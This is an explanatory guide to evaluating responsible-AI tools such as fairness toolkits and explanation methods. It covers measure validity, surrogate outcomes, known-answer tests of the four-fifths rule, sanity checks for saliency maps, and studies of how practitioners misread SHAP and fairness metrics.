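Something similar seems to happen with AI coding tools. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. Adopting three successive generations of tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. More new apps appeared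 in app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, which means that AI's output is a poor substitute for that effort. Extra code therefore adds little unless people also have more time to review it. The study was not a randomised experiment, so adopters may have differed from non-adopters in ways the matching missed. But an evaluator who treated commits as finished software would have overstated the effect sixfold.

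### When an intermediate outcome can stand in for the final one

In the invented example, the final outcome is that the company's products treat fewer people unfairly. Two intermediate outcomes are that a team notices a disparity and that it makes a lasting fix. Evaluators usually have to settle for intermediate outcomes because the final one comes late and is hard to observe.

Medical researchers have the same problem and have written rules for it. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "surrogate endpoint" for a measure that stands in for what patients experience, such as their symptoms or how long they live. For example, a trial may measure patients' blood pressure instead of whether they have a stroke. Depending on the field and the definition, between 20% and 78% of trials use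 a surrogate as their main outcome, because this makes them shorter, smaller and cheaper. But such trials can mislead people about a treatment's benefits, and they are often too small and short to reveal much about its harms.

*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* sets out the evidence a surrogate needs, following an international body that harmonises medicines regulation. The surrogate should predict the final outcome in population studies, but a correlation alone isn't enough. There should also be a plausible mechanism linking the two, and trials should show that a treatment's effect on the surrogate corresponds to its effect on the final outcome.

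By medical standards, the number of faults that teams find is not yet a fair surrogate for reduced harm, although it is good evidence for the narrower claim that the tool helps people find faults. Finding more faults could plausibly reduce harm, since a team can hardly fix a fault deliberately without finding it. But it is doubtful that a higher count predicts less harm, because a badly built product has more faults to find and may also hurt more people. Trials that measure both the count and the harm could test this, but the reviews of published evaluations found very few trials of any kind.

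The evaluator can improve the evaluation by measuring an outcome closer to the affected people. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* gives an example of a surrogate endpoint from outside drug research: a trial of a programme to improve heart health might measure how much fruit and vegetables people eat. For a fairness toolkit, the error rates of the model now making decisions are closer to the applicants than a list of faults in a team's files. Fewer steps that could go wrong then remain between the measured outcome and the effect on applicants, and the evaluator can look for evidence on each.

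Even that may not be close enough. In the Fairlearn lending case, an evaluator who measured only the gap between men's and women's error rates would have missed the rise in wrongful rejections of women. Manyara and colleagues advise trial teams to consider also collecting the final outcome as a secondary measure, partly because it can expose harms. A lender could do this on a small scale by approving a random sample of applicants whom the model would reject and recording how many repay.

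### Whether the measure captures what matters

A good theory of change can still lead to a bad measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the observable quantity that researchers use in its place. A teacher's effectiveness, for example, is a construct. Construct validity is how well the measurements represent the construct, which is always a matter of degree.

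One of their examples is software that chooses patients for programmes of extra medical care in the United States. The programmes are for people with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict future costs instead. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, so the models underestimate their needs, and would do so even if the cost predictions were perfectly accurate. In one model that researchers examined, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

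An evaluator makes a similar substitution when she judges how well a team anticipates harm by counting the concerns it records. She should first check whether the count is reliable, meaning that it stays much the same when the team and product have not changed. An evaluation can't rely on a measure as erratic as the official effectiveness score Jacobs and Wallach cite, on which a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

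Jacobs and Wallach then list seven aspects of validity. The count has face validity if it looks plausible, which is an easy test to pass. It lacks content validity because it leaves out something important, namely severity, and gives a confusing label the same weight as a dangerous diagnosis. It has convergent validity if it broadly agrees with a measure people already have good reason to trust, such as a thorough independent audit. It has discriminant validity if it does not mostly reflect something else, such as how many people attended the meeting.

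Predictive validity depends on whether the count relates to things it does not include, such as later customer complaints. Hypothesis validity depends on whether the count supports what researchers already have reason to believe, for example that teams with more time raise more concerns. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people use the count to make decisions.

The same checks apply when a language model does the scoring, as in Petri. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to models used as judges, associates random errors with poor reliability and systematic errors with poor validity. Averaging many runs helps if a judge model gives the same transcript a different score each time, but not if it always scores politeness as honesty.

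### How a measure goes wrong once people aim at it

Teachers' scores also illustrate how using a measure can have harmful consequences. Many American school districts rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results and used the ratings to decide who kept their jobs. According to Jacobs and Wallach, this led schools to manipulate their scores and encouraged teachers to "teach to the test". The test may have been a reasonable guide to learning that became less reliable once jobs depended on it.

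A company that rewards teams for completing datasheets may similarly get many datasheets filled with text copied from the last project. If it rewards them for finding faults, they may record trivial ones or split one fault into four. If it asks for a smaller gap between groups, a team can comply by treating the better-off group worse. In the lending case, the gap in wrongful rejections between men and women shrank by seven points, and five of those points came from wrongly rejecting more women. Nobody there was trying to cheat, but a manager who saw only the gap could not have known how much of the change came from treating women worse.

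Berman and colleagues draw a related warning from critics of "learning outcomes" in education, who argue that a single measure can stop reflecting what it is meant to represent and can discourage innovation. They suggest adapting a scheme by the education researchers Hussey and Smith, which records both predicted and unpredicted outcomes, whether desirable or undesirable.

This advice is compatible with *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, even though that paper recommends choosing a single primary outcome before the experiment so that researchers can't search through 20 results for a flattering one. The evaluator uses the primary outcome to decide whether the tool achieved its purpose, and the other outcomes, including possible harms that she also lists in advance, to find out what its drawbacks were. She can make the measures harder to game by having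 an outsider score the work and by keeping the results away from anyone who decides on pay or promotion.

### Who decides what counts as fair, or as effective

Fairness is harder to measure than a patient's need for care because people disagree about what fairness is, which is why Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct. Their main example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists showed that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, since equal shares of the Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend.

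Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, it labels 70% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't as high-risk, so the error rates are equal. In one group, 500 people will reoffend. The system labels 350 of them and 100 of the others high-risk, so the label is right 78% of the time. In the other group, only 200 will reoffend. The system labels 140 of them and 160 of the others high-risk, so the label is right 47% of the time. When groups reoffend at different rates, a system that makes mistakes like these cannot equalise both the error rates and how often the high-risk label is right.

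Choosing between the two is a value judgment, and Jacobs and Wallach object that mathematical language hides that choice from the people it affects most. Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, the measure in the lending case, is on the error-rate side of this dispute. The phrase "a suitable metric" in the 100-team example leaves a similar choice unstated. An evaluator who accepts only equal error rates would count a team as a failure even if it had good reasons to prefer a label with a consistent meaning. She should say which understanding of fairness she is using and why, and decide before the study which other choices she will accept from teams.

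The tool's makers, or the company that pays for the study, usually decide what counts as success. Berman and colleagues argue that if a tool is supposed to reduce discrimination, the people who face that discrimination may need a say in whether it has worked, and could help design and run the evaluation. They acknowledge that how to arrange this is still an open question.

Medicine provides a partial model. Manyara and colleagues used a survey of 195 people, including patients and members of the public, to help decide what their checklist would require of trial reports. Four of these patients and members of the public are also co-authors. Researchers using the checklist are asked to report whether they told participants that the trial used a surrogate endpoint. The team found no published report that did this well, so they and the patient co-authors adapted an example from a trial protocol.

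Affected people can judge which outcomes matter and how much, though they won't all agree and most have no special knowledge of how to separate a tool's effect from a confounder's. In the lending case, borrowers who have defaulted and rejected applicants could have helped decide how to weigh the two kinds of error.

### Matching the method to the claim

Once the evaluator has written down the steps and chosen her measures, she can look for the cheapest method that could support the claim. A larger study of the wrong kind doesn't help. If 200 data scientists say they are satisfied with a tool, that is no better evidence that a product has changed than if 20 say so. None of the methods in the table is enough to support a claim that a tool reduces harm, because that claim also requires data on what happened to the people affected.

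| Claim | Cheapest method that can support it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is correct | Run it on data for which the right answer is known | Whether anyone but its makers can operate it |
| The tool is usable | Watch a handful of intended users attempt a realistic task without the makers' help | Whether they reach better conclusions with it |
| The tool helps people find faults | Plant known faults, and compare what people find with the tool and without it | Whether anyone would fix the faults |
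| The tool changes the product | Randomly give the tool to some of the teams working on the same task, and have someone who doesn't know which teams had it test what they build | Whether teams would do the same under ordinary pressure at work |
| The tool changes practice | Follow teams at work for months, alongside similar teams without the tool | Whether affected people are better off |

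## Testing the tool itself before anyone uses it

An evaluator can learn a lot about a responsible-AI tool before recruiting any practitioners. The easiest check is to give the tool a problem whose answer she already knows, which may take an hour. Building demonstrations, measuring performance and asking experts to review the design usually take more work, and training simulated users takes more still. A study with people can be far more expensive. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) cites estimates of $10,000 to $50,000 for a usability test with five participants.

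### A known-answer test of a fairness metric

The evaluator works out a small example by hand and checks that the toolkit gives the same answer. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and a model selects 30 of the women and 40 of the men. Under the four-fifths rule, part of American employment guidelines from 1978, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The women's rate divided by the men's is 30% / 40%, or 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the model fails the rule.

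Then she swaps the codes in the data, so that 1 means "rejected". The applicants' outcomes are the same, but a toolkit that treats 1 as the good outcome now compares rejection rates of 70% for women and 60% for men. If it divides the smaller rate by the larger, it reports 0.86, and the model passes. The gap is still 10 percentage points, but the ratio changes because it also depends on how large the two rates are. The effect is greatest when selection is rare. A model that selects 1% of women and 2% of men has a selection ratio of 0.5 and a rejection ratio of 0.99.

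This mistake would be easy to make in the Fairlearn lending case, where the model predicts default and a data scientist might code a predicted default as 1. Error rates have the same problem. The original lending model wrongly rejected 27% of the women who would have repaid and 35% of the men, a ratio of 0.77. It therefore correctly approved 73% of those women and 65% of the men, a ratio of 0.89. A toolkit that applied the 80% threshold to both measures would fail the model on wrongful rejections and pass it on correct approvals.

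Even specialists make such mistakes. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) warn that swapping the outcomes changes the metric, but their formula just gives the reciprocal of the original ratio. In the hiring example, the reciprocal is 1.33, whereas dividing women's rejection rate by men's gives 1.17. Another of their formulas sets an upper limit of 5 instead of 1.25. Putting simple numbers into either formula exposes the error.

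A short set of invented cases can test for the likeliest mistakes:

| Test data | Right result | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates of 30% and 40% | 0.75, a fail | Faulty arithmetic |
| The same data with the codes swapped | 0.75 again, or a warning | Assuming that 1 is always the good outcome |
| Rates of 35%, 40% and 50%, where the 40% group is the largest | 0.70 for the lowest group, a fail | Comparing with the largest group, which gives 0.88 and a pass |
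| Rates of 40% and 50% | 0.80, a pass, because the rule covers only ratios below four-fifths | Failing a model at exactly 0.80 |
| No one selected from either group | No ratio | Reporting a pass |
| 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men selected | 0.75, with a warning about small numbers | Hiding that one more woman would raise the ratio to 1 |

The third and fourth cases matter because a widely used definition of the metric compares every group with the majority and counts exactly 0.80 as a failure. Watkins and colleagues trace this definition to a 2015 paper.

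### What the toolkit must tell its user

A toolkit can pass all the arithmetic tests and still mislead someone who enters the wrong code for an outcome. Its documentation therefore has to state which outcome counts as favourable, which group the others are compared with and where any threshold comes from. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does the first properly by defining 1 as the favourable outcome before giving the formula for the ratio. But a user in a hurry may not read the documentation, so the toolkit would be safer if it printed the favourable outcome beside the result. A data scientist who had entered the wrong code would probably notice the mistake on seeing "Favourable outcome: rejected".

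The 80% threshold calls for caution because the rule was written for employment decisions, and even in those cases American courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. In February 2022, Watkins and colleagues found that six of seven fairness toolkits suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas also applied it to other measures, such as false positive rates. *fairmodels* (2021) presents a toolkit that applies the threshold to every metric by default, though it advises users to consider whether their case needs a different standard.

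Fairlearn was the only toolkit without a suggested threshold. But Watkins and colleagues mention a data scientist who looked for one there, didn't find it, and took the 80% figure from another toolkit, AI Fairness 360. Fairlearn's makers might have prevented this by explaining why no single threshold suits every case.

The documentation should also carry a date, because the law can change. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the federal employment commission's guidelines on disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes regardless of intent, are unconstitutional. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not change the statute or end private and state-law claims. According to the National Law Review, the commission plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines on employee selection, with final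 action projected for November 2026. A toolkit that presents 0.80 as a legal requirement may soon be out of date about hiring, and it was already wrong about lending.

### How doubtful measures spread from tool to tool

The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, looked for unsuitable measures in tools that governments and international bodies publish. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed more than 30 tools and related documents, 18 of which fully met their definition of an AI governance tool. They also interviewed experts and read research from 2017 to 2023 that criticised measures of fairness and explainability.

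Kaye and Dixon chose three measures from this research to look for. One was the four-fifths rule, built into software and used out of context. The others were SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's individual decisions. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs, so an applicant's income might add 0.92 to a score and the age of her house might subtract 0.22. LIME makes small random changes to the case and fits a simple model to the results. Their main objection to SHAP and LIME is that simple approximations can misrepresent a complex model.

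Seven of the 18 tools (39%) mention, recommend or incorporate at least one of the three. Only one names the four-fifths rule itself, while others name toolkits that contain it. For example, the US Government Accountability Office's framework for federal agencies gives AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider. An official who follows that suggestion could end up using an 80% threshold that the framework never mentions.

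The 39% includes tools that only mention the doubtful measures as well as tools that run them. Singapore's AI Verify software runs SHAP, while Chile's standard bidding terms only mention that a supplier could use LIME. One document from Singapore's central bank suggests SHAP or LIME but cautions that they may introduce bias. The OECD's catalogue counts as a single tool, although 15 of its entries, including InterpretML, involve the doubtful measures. SHAP and LIME also have legitimate uses, so an evaluator should check what a tool uses them for before marking it down.

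Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, agreed with the concerns. She told Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, that the OECD cannot vet every tool in the catalogue and does not endorse any. It was working on a way for people to report problems. Kaye (2025) later studied cases from Canada, Chile and Singapore in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*. She still wants tools assessed before release, but concludes that some shortcomings may appear only when people use a tool.

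### Sanity checks for explanations

Explanation methods are harder to test than a ratio because nobody has a correct explanation to compare their output with. But an evaluator may know how an explanation should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. If a model recognises a bird, for example, the map might highlight the beak and wings.

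In their first test, they replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This destroyed what the model had learned, so a map that depended on it should have changed. In the second test, they trained a model on the same images with the labels shuffled. The model could memorise the labels but could not learn any real connection between birds and the word "bird". Its maps should have differed from those of a properly trained model.

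Simple gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output, passed, as did a method called Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the model's upper layers. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and uses no information about the model. A person could easily mistake a neat outline of a bird for an explanation of the model's decision.

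Binder, Weber and colleagues later showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023) that uninformative, noise-like maps can score very well on these checks, because they change whenever anything in the network changes. They also found that parts of the network that were strongly active before the upper layers were randomised tend to keep contributing afterwards, so a good map might change only partly and score worse as a result. The checks are still worth running because they can expose a map that ignores the model, but they are a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

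Newer explanation methods have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder splits the internal activity of a language model into thousands of features that people or other models can try to label. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the technique to untrained models with random weights. Automated scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model has learned.

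In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explainability researchers as a field build methods before deciding what the methods are for. They had an AI model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Some 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model being explained does, but this figure does not show whether the tests were good. The AI's answers agreed with the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25.

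Practitioners seem no better able to check explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, and 15 of them did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while ten cited rigorous research behind it. Most still found the methods helpful. They may be right, since an imperfect explanation can lead someone to a real bug, but an evaluator would want to confirm the bug before crediting the explanation.

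### Scoring tools that search for failures

Some tools search for groups of inputs on which a model fails, without a list of groups to check. For example, an image classifier may be accurate overall but miss boats on dry land, because nearly every boat in its training data was on water. A benchmark for these tools starts with models whose weak groups are known. The tool receives the images, the correct labels and the model's predictions, but not the groups, and returns sets of images on which the model may do badly.

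One common score is precision at ten, the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a set that belong to the hidden group. If eight of the ten show boats on land, the score is 80%. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compared tools this way in 1,235 test settings covering photographs, medical images and time series. The paper's own tool, also called Domino, performed best, identifying 36% of the hidden groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but it still missed almost two-thirds of them.

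Precision at ten doesn't show how much of a group the tool has found, or how many false leads it produced. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) addresses both. Suppose a model has five known weak groups and a tool returns ten sets of images. Six sets fall mostly inside the weak groups, and together they cover three of the five groups well enough to count. The discovery rate is then 60% (three of five groups), and the false discovery rate is 40% (four of ten sets). An evaluator needs both rates, since a tool could raise its discovery rate by returning hundreds of sets that a practitioner would have to sift through.

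With real photographs, an apparent false lead may be a genuine weakness in the model that the benchmark's makers did not know about. Plumb and colleagues therefore generated simple artificial images, which gave them much more control over where the model would fail. This makes the test less realistic, because failures in a working product rarely fall into such neat groups. Neither score measures whether people using such a tool would find the fault.

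### Demonstrations, speed and stability

A demonstration is more informative when someone other than the toolkit's makers picks the problem. Ledo and colleagues describe makers who rebuilt well-known earlier systems, which at least gave readers something to compare the results with. Only five of the 68 papers they reviewed included case studies of larger projects. They also want makers to discuss what does not work well. A useful demonstration of a fairness toolkit would include data with six ethnic groups, some of them tiny, and with sex missing from a tenth of the records.

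Performance tests need a standard, such as an accepted minimum or the best existing tool. Ledo and colleagues suggest trying to disprove a toolkit's technical claims, for example by increasing the load until the toolkit fails. SHAP can be slow to compute, so an evaluator might time it on a dataset as large as the practitioners' own. Stability matters at least as much. LIME samples at random, so running it twice on the same decision can produce different explanations. An evaluator could run it 20 times on one rejected loan application and count how often the main reason changes. If it changes often, a lender should not give that reason to the applicant.

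### Expert review, by people and by AI

In a heuristic evaluation, usability experts check a design against a set of principles, often Jakob Nielsen's ten, which include preventing errors and keeping the user informed. None of the papers that Ledo and colleagues reviewed used outside experts for these evaluations, partly because toolkits are complex and take time to learn. The makers judged their own designs, so they could interpret a principle loosely or leave out an inconvenient one. Evaluators of fairness toolkits could add their own principles, such as "The favourable outcome appears beside every ratio."

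AI can now do some of this work. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4 screenshots from two apps and asked it to apply Nielsen's principles. It found 73% of the usability problems in one app and 77% in the other, while five experienced human reviewers together found 57% and 63%. GPT-4 was particularly good at spotting inconsistent layouts, and its performance held steady from task to task while the humans' declined. But it sometimes misunderstood parts of the interface and struggled with problems that involved more than one screen. Its results were stable across two accounts over three months.

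The human result may have been easy to beat. In an older study that Zhong and colleagues cite, three to five usability specialists found between 74% and 87% of the problems, though in different interfaces. The prompt also affected GPT-4's results. When the researchers first asked for at least two problems under each principle, GPT-4 listed things that were not problems, such as icons it described as intuitive.

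The AI did much worse in another comparison. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o identified only 21% of the problems that human experts had found in a web system. It also reported 27 new problems, along with several false alarms. The models in both studies are now old, and current ones may well do better. For now, AI is best used as an extra reviewer whose findings a person checks, especially since neither study tested a responsible-AI tool. Much of Fairlearn is code that a data scientist calls from a notebook, so screenshots would show a reviewer very little of it.

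### Simulated users

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tests explanations on simple machine-learning models that stand in for people. The evaluator first chooses a question that a practitioner would use the explanation to answer, such as whether a model has a particular bug. She then gathers many examples with known answers and trains the simulated user to predict those answers from what a person would see, such as the input, the model's prediction and the explanation. The simulated user's accuracy on new examples shows how useful that information is for answering the question.

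A second simulated user is trained without the explanations for comparison. If the first finds the bug in 90% of cases and the second in 55%, the explanations contain information that could help. If both score 55%, it's probably not worth paying people to test that explanation method. Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks: predicting a model's output, finding bugs, and working out how changing an input would change the result. The simulations picked out the explanations that helped people in user studies.

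This makes simulated users good for narrowing ten candidate methods down to two. They are less reliable for predicting how well people will do, because a trained model can pick up a faint pattern across thousands of examples that no data scientist would notice in an afternoon. The simulation also leaves out human boredom, distrust of the tool and misreading of charts.

People can misread a tool's results even when the tool is correct. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what SHAP values meant. Some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular. A fairness toolkit could return 0.75 in every known-answer test, run quickly and satisfy every expert, and the evaluator still wouldn't know whether a data scientist would choose the right outcome to measure or what she would do after seeing the result.

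## Watching practitioners use the tool

An evaluator has to watch a data scientist to learn what she does after a toolkit gives her a ratio of 0.75. Think-aloud sessions, in which participants talk through a set task, are easy to compare because everyone does the same thing. A contextual inquiry shows more of the job because the researcher watches people do their own work, ideally where they usually do it. But few lenders would let an outside researcher watch someone handle real loan applications, so researchers often combine the two methods. They supply the data and the task, let participants explore freely, and ask about anything puzzling.

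### How to run the sessions

Participants should be people who would use the tool at work, and the evaluator has to check this. To recruit for *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) advertised on LinkedIn and Reddit and received replies from 400 people with high scores on a validated test of AI literacy. In the interviews, most of these people knew much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the session. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through university newsletters, industry groups and trusted contacts. They also dropped a questionnaire in which people rated their own AI literacy, because almost everyone gave themselves high marks. In the second round, they found 23 data scientists whose knowledge they could confirm, but none was older than 30.

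The task should end in a decision, such as whether a model is ready to launch, because a participant can use every part of a tool correctly and still decide badly. The task should not reveal the problem. For example, asking "Is this model unfair to women?" tells the participant which groups to compare.

A well-known public dataset is convenient but can make a tool look better than it is. Toolkits' own examples often use the same few datasets, so a participant can copy the code and get a result without deciding anything. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) avoided familiar data for reasons like this. Participants may also know the answers already. Naqvi and colleagues used the Titanic's passenger list, and many people know that women and first-class passengers were more likely to reach a lifeboat. But when the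 data is unfamiliar, participants may not notice odd results, as when someone who knows nothing about hospitals works with hospital data. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) still used two healthcare datasets, partly because practitioners often build models for fields they don't know well.

Colleagues of the tool's makers bias the result too. They often have the same training and can guess what a confusing label means. They may also hold back criticism of people they work with.

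A guided tutorial gives participants help that most users never get. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) taught ten practitioners for about 40 minutes before testing them on an explanation tool. That makes sense for testing whether people can grasp the idea at all, but a study meant to predict ordinary use should offer only the documentation that comes with the tool. The researcher's questions can also teach participants. Some of Balayn and colleagues' participants said that the discussion had made them more aware of harms than the toolkit had.

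The evaluator records everything she says to the participant, along with the screen, the participant's voice and the code he runs. She also notes which charts and pages of documentation he opens, how long he spends on them, and what he decides and why.

Before the first session, the evaluator writes down what correct use would look like. Researchers who study automation call relying on a tool too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". The evaluator needs a rule for identifying each that a second person could apply. For example, an observer might record misuse whenever a participant accepts a surprising result without checking the data behind it. Two people should code some of the same transcripts separately and compare their answers.

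Researchers usually stop when new sessions no longer reveal new kinds of behaviour, a point they call saturation. Naqvi and colleagues stopped at 23 participants, when they all agreed they had reached saturation. Deciding when to stop is a matter of judgment, but it helps to calculate how likely a study is to include someone who makes a particular mistake. If one user in five makes it, 11 sessions have a 91% chance of including such a person. If only one in 20 does, the chance falls to 43%. About ten sessions will reveal most of the common mistakes, but finding a rare one that could do serious harm requires a larger study or a different method.

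### Eleven data scientists and a spike at age 38

Later researchers have borrowed heavily from *Interpreting Interpretability*, in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied the misuse of two interpretability tools. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company and identified six problems that often arise when people build models. They then put these problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts who earned more than $50,000 a year.

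Eleven machine learning practitioners, recruited through a company mailing list, each received the data, a trained model, one interpretability tool and a printed tutorial. Six used InterpretML with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a person can plot each contribution. The other five used SHAP to explain a more complex model.

| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Participants who noticed |
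|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Old data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate kinds of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Repeated information | Education appeared once as a category and once as a number | 3 of 11 |
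| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in four uneven bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A question asked how to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish to test further, as noticing a problem. Each question about the data also pointed to the feature that held the problem. The two problems that most participants noticed were the ones the questions came closest to giving away. The other four were faults in the data itself. The 11 participants had 44 chances to notice one of these and did so 11 times.

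The altered ages made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38. One participant saw the jump, could not explain it, and decided it "makes sense". Another ran statistical tests, found that the results matched SHAP's, and gave the highest confidence rating. But the tests used the same altered data, so they could only reproduce the error. Two participants relied on the tools too little, one of them after losing track of how SHAP calculated its scores.

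Even so, when participants rated how confident they were that they understood the charts, the average was 5.6 out of 7. Their trust in the tools rose only slightly during the session, from 3.7 to 3.9 on a standard questionnaire, though 11 people are too few to detect a small change.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. They randomly assigned each person to InterpretML or SHAP, and to real charts or nonsensical ones. For the nonsensical charts, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready to launch. Few people in any group expressed suspicion, and overall, about two-thirds gave the model a high readiness rating.

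The survey also asked people to describe what the charts' axes meant. Only 5.6% accurately described the score on charts that explained a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. Roughly half did not understand the scores at all, often mistaking them for the model's predictions. Many others repeated the axis label.

People who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. Those with more experience of machine learning were also less willing to launch the model. But people who were confident that the explanations were reasonable were more willing to launch it, and those who had seen nonsensical ones were no less confident.

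Everyone in the survey had a tool, so the results can't show whether the charts made anybody's judgment worse. People read InterpretML's charts more accurately than SHAP's, but this comparison calls for some caution. The two tools explained different models, and Microsoft, on its page for *Interpreting Interpretability*, credits its own research division with an algorithm in InterpretML. Bias toward InterpretML is a less likely explanation for the poor results with both tools.

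### Running every fairness metric

Early research on fairness toolkits relied mostly on asking people about them. *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee and Singh, 2021) compared six toolkits and drew on a focus group, interviews and a survey of practitioners. Asking practitioners can reveal which features they want, but they may not know when they are misreading a metric.

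Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues had 11 practitioners think aloud while they tried to use a toolkit. Some removed sensitive features such as race or sex from the data, but a toolkit needs those features to compare groups, and a model may still infer them from something like a postcode. Some participants copied example code, and some reframed their problem to fit the toolkit. A lender would be doing this if it wanted to know whether its interest rates were fair but tested only its approvals because its toolkit handled yes-or-no decisions.

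Balayn and colleagues gave 30 practitioners a hospital's data and asked them to explore whether a model could predict which patients would soon be readmitted. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. After this task, those ten received a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task, predicting how much medical care people would use.

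Twelve of the 30 participants ran every fairness metric the toolkit offered without considering what each one meant or whether it suited the case. They accepted the model once certain numbers, often chosen arbitrarily, looked good enough. Measures of fairness can conflict, as they did in the dispute over COMPAS, so someone who runs all of them will often find one that makes the model look fair.

Six of the ten newcomers worked this way, compared with four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the 11 with the most. How people had learned about fairness may matter more than how long they had worked on it. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly from code ran them all without thinking about their meaning, while all ten who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines judged the metrics by the case at hand.

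The toolkits also seemed to help newcomers think about fairness. They rarely did so before the tutorial, but afterwards they discussed how their models might treat groups differently and what to do about it. However, they all received the tutorial and the researchers' questions along with the toolkit, so the study can't show which made the difference. Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that toolkits affected how people thought about wider harms, such as whether a hospital should use the model at all.

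### What changes with experience, and with language models

Experienced users make different mistakes from beginners. Naqvi and colleagues watched 12 experts and 11 novices use SHAP on the Titanic data. The experts started with their own hypotheses and used SHAP selectively to check them. This kept them from believing every chart, but several wrongly blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and so trusted it less. Only two experts correctly distinguished oddities caused by SHAP from those caused by the data or the model.

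Novices built their understanding around the charts. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and thought a new case fit this pattern. Women were in fact far more likely to survive the disaster, and another novice read this correctly from the charts. An evaluator who listened only for fluent reasoning might have credited both novices.

On ten multiple-choice questions, the novices averaged 81% and the experts 74%. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference to the novices studying the charts more closely. Average confidence was about 6 out of 7 in both groups.

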